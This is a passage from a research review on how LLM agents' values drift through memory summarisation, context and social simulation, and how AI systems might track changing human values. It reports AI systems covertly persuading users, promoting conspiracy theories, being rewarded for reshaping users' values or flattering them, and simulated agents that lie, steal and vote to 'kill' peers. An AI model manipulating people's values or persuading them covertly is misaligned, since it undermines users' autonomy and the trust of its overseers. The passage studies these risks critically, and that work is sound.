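The population figures suggest that most of the distortion came before the repeated interactions, although Atif and colleagues write that such interactions can distort a population's values. On Gemma, the share of traditional, survival-minded agents rose by 28.9 percentage points, but only 6.4% of agents drifted. If the drift figure includes every agent that changed group, at least 22 points of the rise were already present in the first two conversations. On the same assumption, so were at least 23 of the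 27 points for Gemini.

The drift figures may also be too low, because an agent's whole history includes its first two conversations. These make up about a third of the average agent's history and dilute any later change. Comparing the first two conversations with the last two would avoid this.

The failures at the start are uncertain for other reasons. On 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. The topics may also have biased the judge. People discussing unemployment benefits, farm prices or automation in shops may talk about economic security, which a judge could mistake for survival values. The study did not have real survey respondents discuss the same topics, so nobody knows how faithful this judge would have rated them.

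A persuasive communication style was associated with about three times the odds of failure on Gemini and Gemma and five times on GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade makes a model fall back on generic arguments from its training. If so, telling agents to convince each other may weaken the values whose change an experiment is meant to measure.

Leaving out the demographic details seemed to help, though part of the improvement may come from a different mix of agents. When 82 agents received only a value profile, strict faithfulness was 71% on GPT-4o, 68% on Gemini and 39% on Gemma. The researchers chose these 82 to cover all combinations of values evenly, while the full sample had many more agents in the middle of a scale, whom the models portrayed less faithfully. Drift was slightly higher in this group, but on GPT-4o that means three agents out of 82.

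Even the small drift is hard to interpret, because the agent's memory includes an estimate of how each conversation affected its values. An agent that reads that it is becoming more secular may just act more secular to match the estimate. Leaving the estimates out of half the agents' memories could test this.

### A society that changes while its members don't

In Zhou and colleagues' simulated hunter-gatherer society, values cannot shift, because agents never change their type of moral concern and their children inherit it. Each run starts with eight agents, two each of the universal, reciprocal, kin-focused and selfish types. They gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, and they die if their health runs out.

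The agents learn from experience, but only about one another. An agent remembers who robbed it and can avoid the thief, but unlike the people in the ferry experiment, it can't conclude that its own way of deciding was wrong.

The society's morals can still change if some agents die. At the start, two of the eight agents are universal, or 25%. If the two selfish agents starve, the universal share rises to two in six, or 33%, although no agent has persuaded another or learned a new value. Researchers would have to follow individual agents to distinguish this from a change in the agents' values, because surveys of the whole group before and after could show the same shift in either case.

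The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful. They benefited from the universal agents' help and spent their own surplus on their children. When food was scarce, some selfish agents attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent was a threat.

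Universal agents survived every run in which agents couldn't see each other's types. They help everyone, so they don't have to work out whom to trust, and others are unlikely to mistake them for selfish. Zhou and colleagues conclude more generally that universal concern does best when others are hard to judge, but their counts support this only for hidden types. When agents had less time to talk, which the researchers also say makes judgement harder, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. With four runs per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated only the plentiful setting on other models, where kin-focused agents again did best.

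These agents mostly behaved as their types required. Another model could infer an agent's type from its behaviour with 89% accuracy, perhaps because the types are simple and the program checks each plan against the agent's type before the agent acts. The same check would block moral learning, because the program would correct any change of values as a mistake.

### Stories, long sessions and simulated towns

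In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had ten mostly older models read stories about crime, bullying or betrayal before answering moral questions. Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%, and the stories had more effect when told in the first person than in the third. Some models became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while others condemned harmless behaviour.

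Yu and colleagues describe this as a weakening of the models' alignment. However, the stories were still in the prompt when the models answered, so the experiment shows an effect of context, not a lasting change of values. The baseline had no story, so some of the drop may be due to the presence of a long, irrelevant text. A neutral story of the same length would be a better control.

Ordinary reading can have a similar effect. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27% of political questions after reading long political texts. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, which suggests that the overall framing mattered more than particular facts. After doing research online, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices in tasks where each option implied a position. Geng and colleagues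 tested the models immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the changes last.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a long session by copying an agent partway through, asking the copy an unrelated question and then discarding it, so the question cannot affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they also ask the question after meaningless text of the same length. After a long coding session, a model that usually says it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. In one such session, 17 of 23 models moved noticeably away from their usual manner. The shift was present at the first checkpoint and did not build up steadily. Automatically shortening the session's text did not reliably remove it.

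One short reminder largely restored the models' usual manner, but its wording included the claim that they had no aesthetic preferences, which practically supplied the expected answer. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because ratings from the five judging models differed even on its average direction across all 57 sessions. Ding and colleagues say they measured the models' manner of responding, not a hidden personality.

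*ContextEcho*'s sessions were mostly about coding, but moral discussion may affect models more. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their usual assistant role when coding or writing and moved furthest from it in conversations about emotional problems or philosophy.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns that ran for up to 15 days, with agents that had diaries and other lasting memories. According to the company's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a town of their own but did in a town they shared with other companies' models. The company suggests that they learned unsafe norms from their neighbours, but its figures come from one representative run, and it does not present them as causal claims.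 The agents may instead have kept their values and responded to a more dangerous town. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports on a sequel in which agents accepted false information and voted to "kill" another agent, but voting on false information doesn't require a change of values either.

### How summaries can distort a memory

An agent that works for months cannot keep rereading its full record, so many systems shorten it. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term *semantic drift* for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. A note that the woman at dinner "felt uneasy about pork but still eats her mother's roast" might become "is uneasy about meat" and then "opposes eating meat". An agent playing her from the last note would seem to have undergone a moral change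 that never happened.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence of such damage. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write notes on the puzzles, updating the notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote notes on the whole set at once, it still solved them all. The experience was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

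Newer models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80% with them and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58% with them, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no notes.

Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped together puzzles that needed different solutions and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Dropping conditions would be especially harmful in ethics, where "break a promise if someone's life depends on it" could turn into "promises can be broken". But the tasks were puzzles and other practical problems, and nobody has shown that moral principles degrade at the same rate.

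The damage also depends on how the memory works. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) explains that a system that keeps the original records can look up a detail missing from its summary. If it has discarded them, every later summary is based on one that already lacks the detail. In a test of a different memory system, *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) found that 20 rounds of reorganisation, about ten times the usual number, reduced rare-fact retention and answer quality by only 12% to 13%, and that invented content did not accumulate. Still, exceptions to a moral rule may be among the rare facts that such a system loses.

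### Telling the three apart

Researchers could find out why the canteen agent stopped ordering pork by testing two copies of it. One copy would keep its notes but start a new session with a new job, such as buying food for a school. The other would stay in its current session and job but have complete records of the same events instead of its shortened notes. Each explanation for the agent's change predicts a different pair of results from the two copies.

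| Cause of the change | New session and job, same notes | Same session and job, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | Still no pork | Still no pork |
| Changed role or context | Pork returns | Still no pork |
| Memory error | Still no pork | Pork returns |

The researchers would need to question each copy many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. They would also need to question the agent before the two months began. Atif and colleagues' results show why, since an agent that never expressed its assigned values can't be said to have lost them.

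An accurate note can still mislead an agent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences, such as a concern for cost, in agents' memories and gave them tasks where the preferences did not apply. The preferences worsened the agents' actions in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The canteen agent might have a correct note that its manager doesn't eat pork and apply it to the patients. Both copies would then keep avoiding pork, as if the agent's values had changed.

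Questions about other cases would help show whether the agent's values have changed or it is only following a note about pork. If it now gives more weight to animal suffering, it should also be less willing to buy eggs from caged hens, which the note gives it no reason to avoid. The researchers should also ask how much it thinks pigs suffer, because it may have learned a new fact without changing its values.

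*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 American adults on how talking a decision over with a chatbot affects what people prioritise. Those who did so shifted towards personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. Researchers who test people or models only once, straight after a conversation, may therefore mistake a passing change for a lasting one.

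Deleting the notes of an agent of this kind would restore its original behaviour, so a sceptic could object that its values never changed. This is true of the underlying model, but the agent that plans the menus consists of the model and its notes together. People's values may also depend on what they remember. The objection is stronger if the notes contain a conclusion such as "you now care about animals", since the agent may then only be following a description of itself. The full records in the test should therefore include what happened and what others said, but leave out any statement of how the agent's values changed.

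## AI systems that must follow changing human values

An agent can end up with different values from its users because its own values drift or because theirs change. For example, a company might train an assistant on what its users find acceptable, and over the next ten years many of them might come to think that eating meat is wrong. Unless the company updates the assistant, it will keep acting on values that many of its users no longer hold.

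### How far behind a system falls

Suppose the share of people who think eating meat is wrong rises by d percentage points a year. After each annual survey, the company moves the assistant's estimate of that share a fraction K of the way to the survey result. This is the running-value rule from the ferry experiment, with K as the learning rate.

If the estimate was g points too low after one update, it is g + d points too low by the next survey, and the next update shrinks this to (1 − K)(g + d). The gap stops growing when g = (1 − K)(g + d), which gives

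g = d(1 − K)/K

With K = 0.2 and d = 1, the gap is 0.8/0.2, or 4 points. An assistant that started with an accurate estimate would be 3.6 points behind after ten years.

A higher K shortens the lag but makes the estimate more sensitive to survey errors. With K = 1, the estimate repeats the latest survey. With a lower K, it averages many surveys, and their errors partly cancel. If the survey errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, they cause an error in the estimate with a standard deviation of σ√(K/(2 − K)). The table assumes d is 1 and σ is 3 points.

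| K | Lag | Error from surveys | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A K of about 0.5 works best here, but a very low K would be better if opinion were not changing. The company can't know in advance whether a 3-point rise is the start of a trend, a sampling error or a reaction to last week's news.

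### Nine centuries as a test

A system could also estimate the trend in people's values and aim ahead of the latest survey. This removes the lag while the trend continues, but overshoots when it ends. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasting with following the latest values, using nine centuries of writing.

Two sizes of the language model Llama 3 were trained further on text from each century between 1221 and 2022. The text totals 38 gigabytes and is nearly all in English. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. Each model's answers to a questionnaire are converted into 19 numbers, such as how often it puts one moral rule above others. Two models count as close if their lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in similar directions.

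The benchmark has three tasks. In *follow*, an AI system receives the preferences of each century's model in turn and has to match that century's values. In *predict*, it receives the same preferences but scores higher for resembling later centuries in its values. In *co-evolve*, the stand-ins for people also train on the system's output, and the score depends on how close the stand-ins come to the values of later centuries.

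The *lifelong* baseline reapplies an ordinary alignment method in every century. The *extrapolative* baseline first forecasts what people will prefer and then trains the system on the forecast. Each preference is a choice between two responses, recorded as +1 or −1. If people's choice changed from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, linear extrapolation gives +3 and +5 for the following two centuries. The forecast therefore puts extra weight on preferences that have just reversed.

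The table shows scores with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices without first building a separate model of what they like. The *follow* and *predict* scores are for versions that build on the previous century's system. Higher scores are better within each column.

| Method | Follow | Predict | Co-evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolative, first-order | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
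| Extrapolative, second-order | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting did slightly worse than following even on *predict*, and helped only on *co-evolve*. Results were erratic with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does build a separate model of people's preferences. On *predict*, the second-order method beat the lifelong one by 12.6 points when each century's training started afresh, but lost by 5.2 when training built on the previous system. On *co-evolve*, both extrapolative methods left these models unable to follow instructions.

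Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and their formula is another reason for caution. Taken literally, it makes the first-order method repeat the latest preferences, as the lifelong method does. If their code follows the formula, any difference between the two methods is noise. With reinforcement learning, that difference reached 18 points on *predict*, more than forecasting raised or lowered the score in any comparison on that task.

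The models are also doubtful stand-ins for historical people. Each is a modern model with some extra training on old text, and Qiu and colleagues concede that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

The scoring on *predict* and *co-evolve* also treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues consider this neutral because it assumes no particular direction of progress, but a system that scored well would have followed whatever changes in values occurred, including those that accompanied the rise of factory farming of pigs in the twentieth century.

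Later work seems to have taken up progress alignment, the general aim behind ProgressGym, more than the benchmark. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym in a growing body of work on systems that adapt as norms change. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) includes progress alignment in a proposal for humans and AI to shape their values together. Qiu later studied the feedback loop that *co-evolve* imitates.

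### A system that influences what it measures

The tracking formula assumes that the system does not affect how opinion changes. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as a two-way process, in which interacting with AI may also move people away from their own ideals.

Suppose that people move towards the assistant each year by a fraction m of the gap between their views and its estimate. A lagging assistant then holds them back. If v is the yearly change in opinion that remains, v = d − mg, and the lag is now g = v(1 − K)/K. Together these give

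v = d / (1 + m(1 − K)/K)

With K = 0.2, d = 1 and m = 0.25, opinion rises by only half a point a year and the lag falls from 4 points to 2. The assistant would have halved the speed of the change it was meant to follow, but the company would think the assistant had become twice as accurate. With m = 0.01, the trend would slow by only 4%.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a more extreme outcome, in which a population becomes permanently attached to a false belief. N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a noisy private measurement. The system combines people's current estimates, and each person combines the system's answer with their own evidence. The system gives each person's stated certainty a weight of λ₁, and people give the system's stated certainty a weight of λ₂. People mistakenly treat the system's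 answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier opinions.

When one person passes a piece of evidence to the system, the system gives it weight λ₁ and broadcasts the result to N − 1 people, who each give that result weight λ₂. The group has then counted the same evidence another (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, this product is about 0.25, so each repetition adds less than the last. With both weights at 0.2, it is about 4, so each repetition adds about four times as much as the last, and errors in the early measurements outweigh anything people observe later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1 and, with probability 1, fails to reach it if the product is larger.

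A chatbot with millions of users would easily pass this threshold, but only if it treated each user's view as a separate piece of evidence. If it averaged their views and claimed no more certainty than a typical user, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their model also assumes that there is a true answer, so it applies most directly to the facts behind moral views, such as how much pigs suffer.

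In one set of simulations, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano started with opinions from a Reddit forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model summarised everyone's opinions, and the agents revised theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. In one run, the agents started in two camps, with an average opinion near the middle of the scale, and ended at about 0.9 out of 1. Averaging would have left them in the middle, so the feedback loop alone can't explain this shift. The model's own leaning might explain it, and a comparison with an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions would help to separate the two effects.

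Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a site that gave access to OpenAI's models for a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, the estimated effect of new versions was negative in all six analyses but statistically significant in only two.

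They call this early-stage evidence. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides learning from more recent human data, and any of these other differences could change what people write about. People can also write about fewer subjects without agreeing more on any of them.

Keeping a system's values fixed is also risky. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how norms change when people use AI often, and find that lock-in is a prominent risk when alignment does not adapt. Frequent retraining reduces that risk, but it also speeds up a feedback loop in which the system learns from users it has already influenced.

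### How strongly chatbots move opinion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

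A one-point change is small, but polls on moral issues often move by less than a point a year. If a chatbot could repeat the effect every eight weeks and the changes lasted, it would change moral views faster than most trends do. The experiment doesn't show whether either condition holds.

Openly persuasive conversations have large immediate effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including world champions. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But when the researchers asked people about the policy issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

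Chatbots can also change people's views when persuasion is not their purpose. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which 2,500 people used a biased AI to help them write about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the AI's position, even when they were warned about the bias.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nothing comparable to the persuasion found in studies has shown up outside them. This is somewhat reassuring about political campaigns, but less so about slow drift in people's values, because if most people use similar assistants, there may be no unaffected group to compare them with.

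### Initial, current and final values

If a system can change people, its designers must decide which version of a person it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

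An assistant that serves Alice's initial values refuses to order her fast food, while one that serves her current values places the order. An assistant that serves the values she ends up with may do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she becomes happy to eat fast food regularly.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's values as a *reward function*, which scores each thing the system might do, and let the system's actions change that function. In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. After a day with them, he scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. The table shows the total scores for different plans.

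| Plan | By his initial values | By his values each day | By his final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days without conspiracy theories | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two days with them | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| Three days without them | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Three days with them | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Over two days, the recommender converts Bob only if it serves his final values. Over three days, it also converts him if it serves the values he has each day, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that much existing technology resembles these two cases. Recommender systems that learn from clicks serve the values users have when they click. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers serve the values people have after the answer has influenced them, which may reward flattery.

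Serving people's initial values isn't safe either. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his values, it would keep him believing in them. It would also push Derek to become a poet, his great ambition, even though he would hate the life once he had it.

The scores can't show which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Bob's case and to that of Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but is glad of the nudges once she has started to exercise. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no rule based only on the scores could treat the two cases differently.

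The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. Its most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Under this rule, the system does nothing for either Bob or Diana.

### Which changes to follow

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to societies, with the public's combined preferences in place of one person's. A company would then have to decide which changes in public values its system should follow.

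An AI system could follow every change in people's values, as lifelong alignment does. Carroll and colleagues describe the intuition behind lifelong alignment as the idea that the present self should judge the present moment. For a society, there is also a democratic argument, since nobody at an AI company would decide which of the public's changes of mind count. But a system that follows every change can satisfy people by changing their values, and it would also follow changes that spread only because people copied each other.

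A more demanding policy is to follow only the changes people would endorse on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt had described ideal observers who are well informed, impartial and otherwise normal. This standard could lead a system to reject slavery even in a society that accepts it.

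But nobody can consult these idealised people. Firth's observer would have to know everything, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. Thinking alone also seems to change moral judgements differently from talking in a group. "What people would endorse on reflection" may therefore have no single answer, and whoever designs the reflection would influence the result.

The remaining option is for an AI system to follow changes in values that people reach through reasons and ignore those that come from conformity. Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics supports a similar approach, as it ties a norm's validity to whether everyone affected could accept it in free argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives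 them.

However, the fact that someone heard reasons is weak evidence that the reasons were good. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems persuaded people largely by making many checkable claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which they were hearing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that language models could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced how well they promoted the theories, so a filter for reasons should at least check that the reasons are factually accurate.

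The more serious objection is that such a filter would discard much of what people learn from experience. The woman at the slaughterhouse and the father whose son came out changed their views without anyone arguing with them. If their experiences count as reasons, defenders of the filter need to explain why years spent living among people who all agree, or talking to a chatbot, should not also count.

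A narrower rule is easier to defend, at least as a start. The system could follow the changes that would have happened without it and discount those it caused. This would stop it from treating its own influence as evidence of what people value, and the company wouldn't have to judge anyone's reasons. The rule resembles one of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives. The company could estimate the system's influence by giving randomly chosen users a different version, as Velez and colleagues did. The estimate would be too low if users of the two versions talked to each other. The rule would also discount good influence, such as an accurate answer about how pigs live, and it wouldn't address conformity among people.

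### Forecasts and filters

Moral argument theory is the best candidate for forecasting how values will change, because argument advantages have predicted American opinion with some success, but it can't predict events that change which arguments people find relevant. The Delft simulation of value change allows new values to appear, but nobody has fitted it to data, so it can't predict which value will appear next or when.

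Training an assistant to match even a good forecast of moral views would be dangerous. If opinion is already shifting by one point a year, and people also move a quarter of the way towards the assistant's view each year, an assistant that always stays four points ahead of them would double the shift to two points a year. The forecast would then appear to have the direction right partly because the assistant had pushed opinion that way. A company could more safely use a forecast to prepare, for instance by testing how its assistant would handle questions about meat if most users came to oppose eating it.

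The formula that De Marzo and colleagues used to explain stuck populations could help filter out conformity, because it separates the majority's pull from an agent's own leaning. But fitting it takes many answers under different majorities, and an ordinary poll records only one answer per person and doesn't show which majority that person had in mind. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule has a related problem, because it fits equally well whether people were persuaded or agreed out of politeness.

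Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner comes closest to filtering for changes that people endorse on reflection. A company might treat a change as endorsed if it brought someone's principles into line with their feelings about particular people. But hatred can change principles in the same way, and the model has no test for whether a feeling should change a principle.

Researchers could in principle ask simulated publics the same question many times, varying the majority view and the arguments presented, but too many language model agents currently fail to express their assigned values even at the start. Repeated private interviews with real people would be slower but more useful, especially if researchers randomly varied what participants learned about other people's views and interviewed them again months later. An AI system might reasonably ignore changes that appeared only after participants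 saw a majority view and later faded.
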